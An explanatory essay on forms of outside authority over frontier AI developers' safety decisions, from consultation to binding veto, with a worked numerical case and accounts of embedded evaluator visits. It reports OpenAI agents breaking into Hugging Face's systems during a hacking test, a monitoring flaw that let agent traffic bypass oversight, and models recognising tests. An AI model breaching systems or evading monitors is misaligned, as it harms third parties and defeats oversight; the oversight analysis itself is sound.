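# Degrees of Outside Authority over AI Developers' Safety Decisions, from Consultation to Veto

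## The decisions at stake and who makes them by default

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train these models and also judge whether a new one is too dangerous to use or sell. An outsider's role in that judgement can range from a chance to comment to the power to veto. How much that role matters depends on which decision it covers and who would otherwise make that decision alone.

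### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A developer usually makes these judgements under a safety framework, its published policy on how it tests for severe risks and responds to any it finds. Anthropic issued the first in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The frameworks began as voluntary documents. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53 obliges a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it, but the developer still writes the text.

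Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards or a halt. Biological weapons are the standard example. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. OpenAI's comparable threshold concerns help for novices who want to create known threats, and OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021. Meta's critical threshold applies only where a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model that offers no more help than a rival's existing product could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Meta's. Under any of these wordings, someone still has to decide how much help is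 "significant".

### The decisions an outsider might influence

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. The earlier ones can make release almost inevitable, so an outsider who is involved only at the end arrives after most of the matter has been decided.

The earliest decision is where to set the threshold. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. The final version of August 2025 left them out, although xAI's Grok 4 model exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyberattack skills. This example comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the fullest study of such frameworks.

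Once a threshold exists, someone must make the threshold decision, which is whether a given model has reached it. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Deciding that a model has not reached a threshold can be harder to justify. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but conceded in the same notice that ruling this out was becoming difficult and took more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). These decisions matter because stronger safeguards are usually required only if the company finds that the model has crossed the threshold.

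A model over the threshold may still go ahead if its safeguards are judged sufficient. No developer that Stelling and colleagues examined sets a measurable standard for that judgement, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards).

The developer next decides whether its own staff may use the model (internal deployment) and whether customers may (release). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats the two as separate stages after research. OpenAI and Anthropic have each paused one of these themselves. Internal use carries its own risks, and OpenAI paused use of a long-running model because monitoring had found behaviour that the tests before deployment had missed. It restored limited staff access in July 2026, according to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*. Anthropic's chief executive,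 Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as reported by Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Withdrawing a model differs from refusing to release it because customers may already depend on it, and if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it can't recall the copies. Frameworks contain little about withdrawal. In its framework, OpenAI commits to halting further development at its Critical thresholds, but Stelling and colleagues found nothing there about withdrawing a deployed model.

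OpenAI has since proposed a much earlier checkpoint. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice at the time.

Amending the framework can change how all of these decisions are made. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023. The latest, 3.4, took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The February 2026 rewrite dropped the company's promise to pause on its own if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, but kept a narrower promise to delay where Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if one developer pauses while others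 continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. Google DeepMind's third version allowed the company to justify a deployment by comparing its risk with that of competitors' models, a provision absent from the second. The reasons for such changes may be good, but an outsider whose role depends on a clause in the framework can lose that role if the company amends the clause.

### Who decides inside the company

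In most companies, the chief executive or a small group of senior executives makes the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy, together make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company does next. Internal committees tend to advise. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. Boards of directors mostly oversee or receive reports, but some can do more. OpenAI's board, which has a committee to review safety decisions, may reverse one where necessary. At Naver, a South Korean company, the board or its risk committee makes the final decision.

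Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how well the frameworks specify all this. They assessed the twelve companies that had kept their promise from Seoul, scoring each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored how the companies identify, analyse and treat risks, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

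In the study's assessment of authority, nine of the twelve companies scored 50% or higher for setting out how they make go/no-go decisions, the strongest result in that part. Yet the study concludes that for significant actions such as pausing development "it is not clear who has final decision or veto rights", while also observing that final authority typically rests with executives. These findings are compatible if a framework can set out every step of a procedure but describe the decisive one with a phrase like "may consider". Clarity also varies by company. OpenAI and Anthropic name their final deciders, but Google DeepMind replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function" in the third version of its framework, and xAI and Cohere scored 10% for their decision protocols.

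The companies have documented few checks on their executives. The median score was zero both for having a dedicated executive risk officer and for having a management-level risk committee. Nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on oversight by a board risk committee, and all twelve scored zero on committing to let external evaluators write their findings without interference.

SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, acknowledges its limits. It assessed companies' written commitments, not their conduct, so a company may behave better or worse than its framework. It used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The gap between commitments and conduct matters less for the question of authority than for most others, because an outsider cannot rely on an unwritten right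 to stop a model.

There is a serious argument for leaving these decisions with the developer. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026), which argues for giving business customers more control over how they use AI, concedes that the developer may see a jump in capability, or signs of biological or cyber misuse, that no customer could observe in time. The paper therefore finds strong developer authority over whether to release a model defensible and often necessary. But this argument compares developers with customers, who see only the finished product. An outside body that saw the same test results at the same time as the developer would not have that disadvantage, so the argument supports giving the decision to those with timely access to the evidence but leaves open whether the developer should decide alone. Anthropic writes that its recommendations for the industry would probably work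 best if third parties judged developers' safety arguments. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that outsiders at most laboratories can currently ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

### Who counts as an outside party

An outside party is a person or body that the developer's management does not employ, direct or freely dismiss. The definition depends on management's control, not on expertise or motive, because management makes the decisions by default. Several familiar figures are borderline cases.

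Independent directors usually qualify as outsiders because they are not employees and shareholders, not managers, elect them. They do not qualify if the chief executive controls enough votes to remove them. Their duties also run to the company, which limits how far they can put the public's safety first. A trust can be more independent. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect members of the company's board, chose its own newest member, the economist Ben Bernanke, in July 2026. Anthropic (2026) describes the trustees as independent of management and investors, with no equity in the company. The trust's roles in the safety policy are less secure than its membership, because the board can amend that policy after consulting the trust.

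Investors easily meet the definition because management cannot dismiss them, but they profit from releases, so meeting it does little to guarantee caution. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that investors in frontier AI are betting on speed, and cite an estimate that Anthropic alone entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

Paid auditors are the hardest to classify as independent or not, because management chooses them, pays them and can decline to renew their contracts. Rosenbacke and colleagues would not count anyone the company pays as independent. The looser definition used here counts an auditor as independent if the terms of the work prevent management from ending it over an unwelcome finding. Anthropic's rules for external reviewers of its risk reports (its written accounts of the risks its models pose and its reasons for going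 ahead) fall between these two definitions. They exclude organisations that have a financial interest in Anthropic or depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, and the trust must approve the choice of reviewer. An assessor who works inside the company's building may or may not be independent. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as pilot assessors. Embedded assessments give independent evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

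The clearest outside party is a government agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. No company's chief executive can dismiss it. Even so, Rosenbacke and colleagues note that governments depend on the companies they regulate for their own operations and, in some cases, for investment and taxes.

### One case under five forms of authority

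Suppose a developer plans to release a new model in six weeks. In a small trial, volunteers with undergraduate training in biology got further in planning how to make a known pathogen with the model than without it. The company's framework sets its biological-weapons threshold at "significant help", and its experts disagree on whether the trial result meets that threshold. If it does, the framework bars release until stronger safeguards are in place. The chief executive and a safety officer will decide. The outside party is an institute of biosecurity experts that management does not control.

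The institute could have any of five forms of authority, and it might have one form over the threshold decision and another over release. For release, the five forms work as follows.

- Under consultation, the institute studies the trial and advises a delay, and the company may release on schedule without giving a reason.
- Under notification, the company must tell the institute by a set date that the model may have reached the threshold and that release is planned, but it needs no answer before going ahead.
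- Under comply or explain, the institute recommends a delay, and the company must either accept it or state publicly why it does not.
- Under conditional sign-off, the company cannot release without the institute's approval, which the institute must give once the company has met stated conditions, such as safeguards that hold against a team of expert testers for a fixed number of hours.
- Under a binding veto, the institute can refuse the release, or halt it after it has begun, on its own judgement of the danger, and the company cannot override it.

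## How to judge how much power an outsider holds

The name of an arrangement is a poor guide to how much power it gives an outsider. A clause headed "independent approval" gives the outsider little more than a chance to comment if the company chooses who that outsider is and may go ahead without an answer. Asking seven questions about the wording is more useful.

### Seven questions for any clause

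The table applies the questions to the biosecurity institute in the invented case. Each pair of clauses differs by one word.

| Question | Weaker clause | Stronger clause |
|---|---|---|
| Which decision does the clause cover? | The institute reviews every *release*. | The institute reviews every *deployment*. |
| Must the developer involve the outsider before it decides? | The company *may* ask the institute before it decides. | The company *must* ask the institute before it decides. |
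| What can the outsider see? | The institute receives all results that the *company* considers relevant. | The institute receives all results that the *institute* considers relevant. |
| What follows if the outsider objects? | The company must *consider* an objection. | The company must *obey* an objection. |
| What follows if the outsider is silent at the deadline? | Silence counts as *approval*. | Silence counts as *refusal*. |
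| What does it cost the developer to go ahead anyway? | The company must justify going ahead *privately*. | The company must justify going ahead *publicly*. |
| Who can change the terms, replace the outsider or enforce them? | The company may amend these terms with the institute's *advice*. | The company may amend these terms with the institute's *consent*. |

Authority over "deployment", rather than "release", also covers use by the company's own staff. Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that outside testing often starts only when a company plans a public launch, so outsiders may never test a model meant only for internal use. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) separates three steps for which a government could require approval: training a model, releasing its weights, and offering access through an API, the interface that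 lets customers' software use the model. A veto over API access alone would leave the company free to publish the weights.

Several companies keep outside involvement optional. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic's policy provides for external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI's for independent ones "when available and feasible". Stelling and colleagues quote a similar passage from OpenAI's framework, which sends certain outside opinions to the company's Safety Advisory Group "if provided". A company could keep all these promises without waiting for an outside opinion. To prevent that, a policy has to say that the company must consult the outsider before releasing a model. If the company can consult the outsider after release, customers may already be using the model by the time the outsider objects.

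How much an outsider can see depends largely on who decides what is relevant. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitoring entirely. METR called some of the flaws "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, and an outsider who received only the documents the company thought relevant would probably have missed them. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, had less access that summer, when they spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into another company's systems. They could not query the model involved. Charnock and colleagues, who describe both visits, propose that evaluators receive whatever they request unless the developer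 has a specific reason to refuse and shares it with them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's later pilot of embedded assessments but judges that it falls short of the employee-level access the company's chief executive had pledged.

A developer may have to consider an outsider's advice, answer it, or obey it. If the answer has to be public, the arrangement is comply or explain. Under conditional sign-off, the institute "shall" approve a model that meets the listed conditions. Under a binding veto it "may" approve the model, so it can also refuse. An objection can also go to someone with more power. Charnock and colleagues list a senior safety employee, an oversight body such as the board, and a government agency as possible recipients.

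The default rule settles what happens if the outsider has not answered by the deadline. *Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004) describes two defaults that the British parliament uses for rules made under powers it has delegated. Parliament has to approve a rule explicitly under the affirmative procedure, while under the negative procedure the rule becomes law unless parliament disapproves it within 40 days. An overworked reviewer will let many deadlines pass, and the default then decides those cases. Some arrangements have no deadline. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026) set up voluntary government testing of frontier models before release. A developer may ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", but the order contains no timeline for a reply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's site.

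That order also illustrates the consequences a developer may face for going ahead anyway. It asks for access for up to 30 days, cut from 90 in earlier plans, and expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing. Formally, a developer can ignore it without penalty. But a legal commentary on Mondaq suggests that taking part may be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that stays out risks national-security scrutiny and harm to its reputation. An essay on Hyperdimensional later that month called the scheme a de facto preapproval regime, citing the government's withdrawal of public access to Anthropic's Fable model and what appeared to be limits on OpenAI's GPT 5.6 at the government's request. Those events are evidence of government power over releases, though they do not show how much of it came from the order. An outsider can also have less power than the law suggests, as when a statute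 forbids a release but sets a fine so small that the company treats it as a fee.

The last question is how easily the developer can undo or ignore the arrangement. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so any power lower down rests on informal agreements that both sides find worth keeping. A developer that has promised in its own policy to obey an outsider is in much the same position as the boss, since it can rewrite the policy. A trust or contract can bind it more tightly, depending on the terms. According to Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust operates under an unpublished agreement, its trustees serve one-year terms, and shareholders have little-understood powers to override it. The power to replace the outsider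 matters as much as the power to rewrite the terms. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* identifies a conflict of interest wherever developers pick their own auditors. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would at least rule out evaluators that a frontier company owns or governs, and any payment that depends on the findings. An institute that cannot go to court over a breach also depends on somebody else to enforce the terms.

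Scoring the seven answers and adding them up would be a mistake, because one weak answer can undermine the strong ones. An outsider with a veto, full access and a strict default has very little power if the company can delete the veto clause next month. Even if nobody can delete the clause, it gives the outsider little power if it covers only the final launch.

### Formal and real authority

The question of what an outsider can see deserves more attention than the rest, because an outsider with weaker formal powers but better information can have more control than one with stronger formal powers. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), the standard account, distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. A party with the right to decide can have little real authority if it knows less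 than the party that makes the proposals.

In their model a principal has formal authority and an agent proposes projects. The principal studies the options and learns what they are worth with probability *E*. The agent learns it with probability *e*. An informed principal picks the project she likes best, which is worth *B* to her. An uninformed principal accepts whatever an informed agent proposes, because a blind choice could be much worse. The agent's favourite is worth less to her on average, a fraction α of *B*, where α measures how far their interests agree. Leaving aside the cost of her own research, she can expect

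*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

The second term covers cases in which the principal has the right to decide but the agent has control. Suppose an outside body with a veto learns the truth about one model in ten, while the developer understands nine in ten of its own models. The body's judgement then settles 10% of cases, and the developer's settles nine-tenths of the other 90%, or 81%. In the remaining 9%, neither knows enough to act.

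*E* falls when a principal has too many subordinates to give each much time. It also falls when a decision is urgent, since the shorter a product's useful life, the more cursory the check. A principal whose interests are close enough to the agent's may not check at all. Late involvement lowers *E* too. Aghion and Tirole observe that company directors and external members of a thesis jury usually have to approve what they receive if they have waited for the finished document. With six weeks before release, the institute in the invented case would be in a similar position unless it had followed the model's development.

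In their model, an agent whose aims differ sharply from the principal's may withhold information, since a better-informed principal is more likely to overrule him. A company that talks freely to an adviser might therefore tell the same people much less once they hold a veto. This is a good reason to include a right of access in the clause that creates the veto, rather than rely on the company's earlier openness.

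A principal who reviews decisions afterwards has an intermediate amount of control, an arrangement Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. The agent starts without her permission, and she may stop him later, but stopping is expensive. She therefore tolerates moderate losses and intervenes only against large ones.

Critics of OpenAI think its nonprofit has formal but not real authority. The nonprofit kept control over certain safety decisions when the company restructured. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) reported seeing early signs that the nonprofit is not exercising the oversight intended under the restructuring agreements, and suggested that it may lack the staff and access to do so. The group acknowledged that much of the relevant information is not public.

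The company can also be the uninformed principal. If it has the right to decide but an adviser understands the danger better, the adviser may in effect decide. The best figures on such advisers come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) examined 409 meetings of the agency's expert committees on human drugs between 2010 and 2021. The committees' votes do not bind the FDA, yet its actions matched 262 of the 298 votes that could be compared, or 88%.

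That figure may not reflect real authority. Daval and colleagues suggest that the committees may persuade the agency, predict what it was going to do anyway, or reflect the way the agency organised them. The FDA also later approved 20 of the 60 new drugs that had received a negative vote. Many of those approvals came years after the vote, when new evidence may have emerged, but the agency usually did not call the committee back to look at it. Even if the committees are highly persuasive when they meet, the word "may" in their terms lets the FDA decide how often to consult them. It held 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021.

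A frontier developer usually knows its own model better than any adviser does. An adviser is therefore most likely to have real authority on questions the company cannot answer itself, such as how hard it is to grow a given pathogen outside a well-equipped laboratory.

### The invented case in numbers

We can compare the five forms using invented figures. Suppose that releasing a model earns the developer 100 and is worth 300 to society, including the developer's 100. An accident would cost 2,000, of which the developer would bear 400 and other people 1,600. The probability of an accident is 20%, or 5% with a safeguard that costs 70. The developer pays for the safeguard only if it releases the model. It cares only about its own gains and losses, and both it and the institute know all these figures.

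| | Developer's balance | Society's balance |
|---|---|---|
| Release without the safeguard | 100 − (20% × 400) = 20 | 300 − (20% × 2,000) = −100 |
| Release with the safeguard | 100 − 70 − (5% × 400) = 10 | 300 − 70 − (5% × 2,000) = 130 |
| No release | 0 | 0 |

Left alone, the developer releases without the safeguard, because its payoff is 20 without it and 10 with it. Society would be better off with no release, and much better off with a release that includes the safeguard. The conflict arises because the safeguard prevents expected losses of 300, but the developer pays 70 for it and saves only 60 itself.

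Consultation changes nothing here, because the developer already knew the figures and declines the safeguard the institute recommends. Notice alone changes nothing either, unless whoever receives it has some power to act. But suppose the institute knows more than the developer and can show that the true risk without the safeguard is 25%. Release without it would then net the developer 100 − (25% × 400) = 0, so the developer would install the safeguard for its own sake. Its choice changes once the risk passes 22.5%. An adviser with no right to decide can therefore determine the outcome, but only if the new facts change what is best for the developer.

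Under comply or explain, the developer compares 20, minus what it would lose by openly refusing, with 10. If it would lose 5 through lost customers and bad press, it refuses and keeps 15. If it would lose more than 10, it complies. The same threshold applies to every other way of getting around the institute. A sign-off rule backed by a fine of 8 would not stop the developer, and neither would one that the board could amend at a loss of 8 from embarrassment. In this example, the questions about the consequences of going ahead and about who can change the terms can both be answered by comparing the developer's loss with 10.

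If the developer can't evade conditional sign-off, it installs the safeguard, because it now earns 10 by releasing the model with the safeguard and nothing by shelving it. Society gains 130. The developer will install the safeguard as long as it costs less than 80. Above that, the developer would lose money on the release, so it shelves the model, although society would still benefit from a safeguarded release up to a cost of 200. At a cost of 100, for example, the developer would lose 20 while society would gain 100. Shelving is still better than the release without a safeguard that the developer would otherwise have chosen, but the rule deprives society of a useful model.

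Making the developer pay for more of the damage is an alternative to bringing in an outsider, but the amount has to fall within a certain range. If the developer bore between about 467 and 600 of the accident's cost, it would install the safeguard unprompted. Above 600, it would shelve the model, because it receives only a third of the benefits of release. Collecting the money is also a problem. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether frontier AI companies will be "judgment-proof", meaning unable to pay the full damages they owe.

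A binding veto gives the same 130 as sign-off if the institute uses it well. If the institute mistakenly refuses the safeguarded model, society loses the 130. But a veto also lets the institute act on dangers that the written conditions missed. Suppose that one safeguard in ten meets every condition but does not work, so that the risk stays at 20%. Releasing such a model leaves society 170 worse off (300 − 70 − 400). An institute that always caught these failures would prevent an average loss of 17 per model, and the veto would beat sign-off as long as the institute wrongly refused fewer than about 15% of the sound models. The choice between the two forms depends mainly on whether a real institute could be that accurate, which is an empirical question.

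An institute that cannot check the safeguard does much worse. It should approve a release only if it thinks the chance that the safeguard is in place exceeds about 43%, because the gain is 130 if the safeguard is there and the loss is 100 if it is not. But a developer that knows nobody can check will leave the safeguard out and keep 20. Society then loses 100 each time if the institute trusts the developer and approves everything, and forgoes 130 if the institute is suspicious and refuses everything. Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal always approves, but they point out that this depends on their assumptions. In their model even a self-serving proposal is no worse for her than doing nothing, which is not true of a dangerous release.

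Economists disagree about whether a less informed party should keep a veto. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that keeping one usually makes that party worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, responded with a model in which a veto is better at any feasible level of conflict, provided that it deters bad proposals. In the invented case, Marino's reasoning favours the veto if the institute can check the safeguard, because the developer then installs it before applying to avoid being refused.

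We can also calculate the effect of the default rule. Suppose that the institute fails to answer one application in five and that a refusal by silence is final. If silence counts as refusal, the developer submits the safeguarded model and society gains 130 four times in five, or 104 on average. If silence counts as approval, the developer can first submit the model without the safeguard. One time in five it gains 20, and otherwise it adds the safeguard and gains 10. Its average is 12, more than the 10 it would gain by submitting the safeguarded model first, but society's average falls to 84. If the delay from each refused application reduces the developer's gain by more than 2.5, the developer does better to submit the safeguarded model from the start, and society gains the full 130 when silence counts as approval. Treating silence as refusal is therefore the better choice only where a developer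 loses little from a refused application.

A refusal doesn't have to keep the AI model from everyone. In Mylovanov's theoretical model, the party with the veto chooses in advance what happens if she uses it. Under certain conditions, a well-chosen fallback lets her reach any outcome that other rules without payments could achieve. The institute could choose release to a few vetted laboratories as its fallback, which would reduce the harm from a mistaken refusal.

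The model leaves out many factors. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and in the invented case the experts cannot even agree on whether the AI system has reached the threshold. If the developer cares about safety for its own sake, advice would have more influence. The developer may also fear a competitor. If a rival is about to release a similar system without a safeguard, shelving this one prevents less harm and forgoes less benefit than the figures suggest. The institute also has its own interests. People will blame it for an accident it allowed, while few will notice the benefits of a system it stopped, so it may refuse too often. It may instead refuse too rarely if it depends on the company for money or access.

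The figures also rest on the assumption that a large enough benefit can offset the harm of an accident. Someone who thinks no commercial gain could justify a 5% chance of a catastrophe would reject the safeguarded release as well, and would not consider a veto of it a mistake. Every calculation above also starts at release, but the company's staff may have been using the model for months by then.

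## Consultation: outsiders advise and the developer decides

A developer that consults an outsider remains as free to act as it was before, but it knows more and will find it harder to claim ignorance later. Suppose the biosecurity institute in the invented case writes to the company that the trial result amounts to "significant help". The company can still release the model on schedule. But if someone then uses the model to make a pathogen, the company cannot plausibly say that nobody had seen the danger, because it has the institute's dated letter on file.

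Written advice gives a nervous company a reason not to consult. Charnock and colleagues note that developers may worry about assessors uncovering improprieties that create legal or reputational risks. A company could avoid receiving written advice by consulting nobody or by taking advice by phone. Consultation therefore constrains a developer most when the developer must consult and the adviser must answer in writing.

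### From the choice of adviser to the decision

The company first decides whether to consult anyone. Anthropic's safety framework leaves that choice to the company with the qualifier "as appropriate", and OpenAI's does so with "when available and feasible". Charnock and colleagues find "as appropriate" in Google DeepMind's framework too. The word "appropriate" doesn't specify a standard or who should apply it, so the company decides. OpenAI's phrase is less strict than it looks, because although an assessor's availability is a question of fact, OpenAI controls many of the relevant facts. It sets the launch date, which may leave an assessor too little time, and it decides who may handle an unreleased model, which may leave nobody eligible. The phrases also don't specify who the adviser should be, how long the test should last or what the company should do with an unwelcome result.

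A developer that wants advice usually picks the adviser. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the company's criteria. Evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models, including how such tests go wrong, and should not hold equity in Anthropic or depend on it financially or operationally.

The next step is to agree on what the adviser will examine. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an association of frontier developers, distinguishes three functions, which would work as follows in the invented case.

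- Confirmation is a check on the developer's own work. The institute would repeat the company's trial, review its design, or examine whether the results support the company's conclusion.
- Robustness testing uses the assessor's own methods. The institute would run a different trial, or try to get dangerous help out of the model despite its safeguards.
- Supplementation provides expertise or staff that the developer lacks. The institute would design the company's trial for it.

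The choice of function limits what an adviser can find. An institute that only repeats the company's trial could confirm every number and still miss a danger the trial was not designed to detect. One that supplements the company's staff is close to a contractor and may have no occasion to disagree with anyone. None of the functions includes approving a release. The Frontier Model Forum writes that outside assessments complement internal safety processes and corporate governance but do not replace them, and that developers use assessors when, and in as much depth as, is most likely to produce useful results. OpenAI takes a similar view of the outside tests it arranged for GPT-5, which covered deception, laboratory planning and cyberattack skills, among other things. The outside teams used their own methods, and their results supplemented OpenAI's evaluations under its own framework.

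Most outside testers have used an API to test a checkpoint, a saved version of the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing only the final checkpoint is inadequate. Some of the worst risks may arise while the company is using the model internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested, in which case its good behaviour is weak evidence that it is safe.

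Timing also matters for confirmation. The Frontier Model Forum observes that a review of test methods is most valuable early, when the developer can still change the design. With six weeks to go, the biosecurity institute could criticise the trial but probably could not get the company to run a better one.

The adviser then reports either to the company alone or to the public as well. Charnock and colleagues list four levels of disclosure: no mention of the review, a statement only that it took place, a summary, and a detailed report. If the developer publishes the findings, it also chooses what to include. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI answered that it reports outsiders' findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents it publishes about its models.

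Finally the developer makes its decision. It owes the adviser no reply.

### Two visits by outside evaluators

An embedded assessor can see much of what an employee sees but, like most employees, does not decide whether to release a model. In the first two embedded assessments, both of which involved METR, the assessors had extensive access but no power to decide.

David Rein carried out METR's three-week test of Anthropic's agent monitoring alone in March 2026. According to METR (2026), Anthropic gave substantial access to the relevant systems and made staff available to answer questions. Rein found several new vulnerabilities and suspected that 5 to 20 basic ones remained. He expected that the monitoring would very likely catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model within days or weeks, though not every attack. METR judged that none of the flaws severely undermined the main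 claims in Anthropic's risk report on the model then in use.

Anthropic received Rein's 26-page report. Only some of his METR colleagues received a copy, and it was redacted. METR published a short account that month and fuller findings in May, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic fixed one bug within 24 hours of its discovery and later patched some of the other flaws.

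That is a good result for advice that Anthropic was free to ignore. But this kind of advice is the easiest to follow, because a company has good reason to fix a hole in its own security and the fix may take an afternoon. Rein's visit provides no evidence of what Anthropic would do if an adviser recommended something expensive, such as a three-month delay.

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skills. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days to understand why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis. OpenAI set the dates that the investigators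 could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI requested on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat.

The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and read agents' unedited reasoning. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers, and they could request data from OpenAI's infrastructure but not retrieve it themselves. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. On the first two visits, the team worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After the team objected in its drafts that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited it back and supplied 1,196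 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the earlier set. Until that third visit, the investigators had believed that a term in the agents' messages referred to a project phase, when it was actually the name of an agent that had helped to organise the others. METR reports that both return visits led it to revise and expand the report significantly.

OpenAI had wide control over what METR could publish. METR could describe the scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI allowed METR to publish thirty of the more than one hundred verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning in its private report. METR nonetheless stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from redactions METR had marked. OpenAI then published its own report, which drew partly on the investigation. METR did not see that report beforehand and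 had not agreed to check it.

OpenAI, the company under investigation, chose the period, had a say in the questions, held the data and could edit the text. It also returned twice to fill gaps the investigators had identified, which suggests it cared about more than appearances. The investigators learned much more than any outsider had before, but they still had no formal power over OpenAI when the six days ended.

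### The chief executives' commitments

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this whether or not others did the same. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also expressed general support.

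Anthropic was the first to act, announcing on 15 October that a METR team had begun work and that it was also using SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. The METR team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The publication terms are better than OpenAI's were in the summer. Anthropic cannot veto publication, according to Сизов's report for a Ukrainian news site, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

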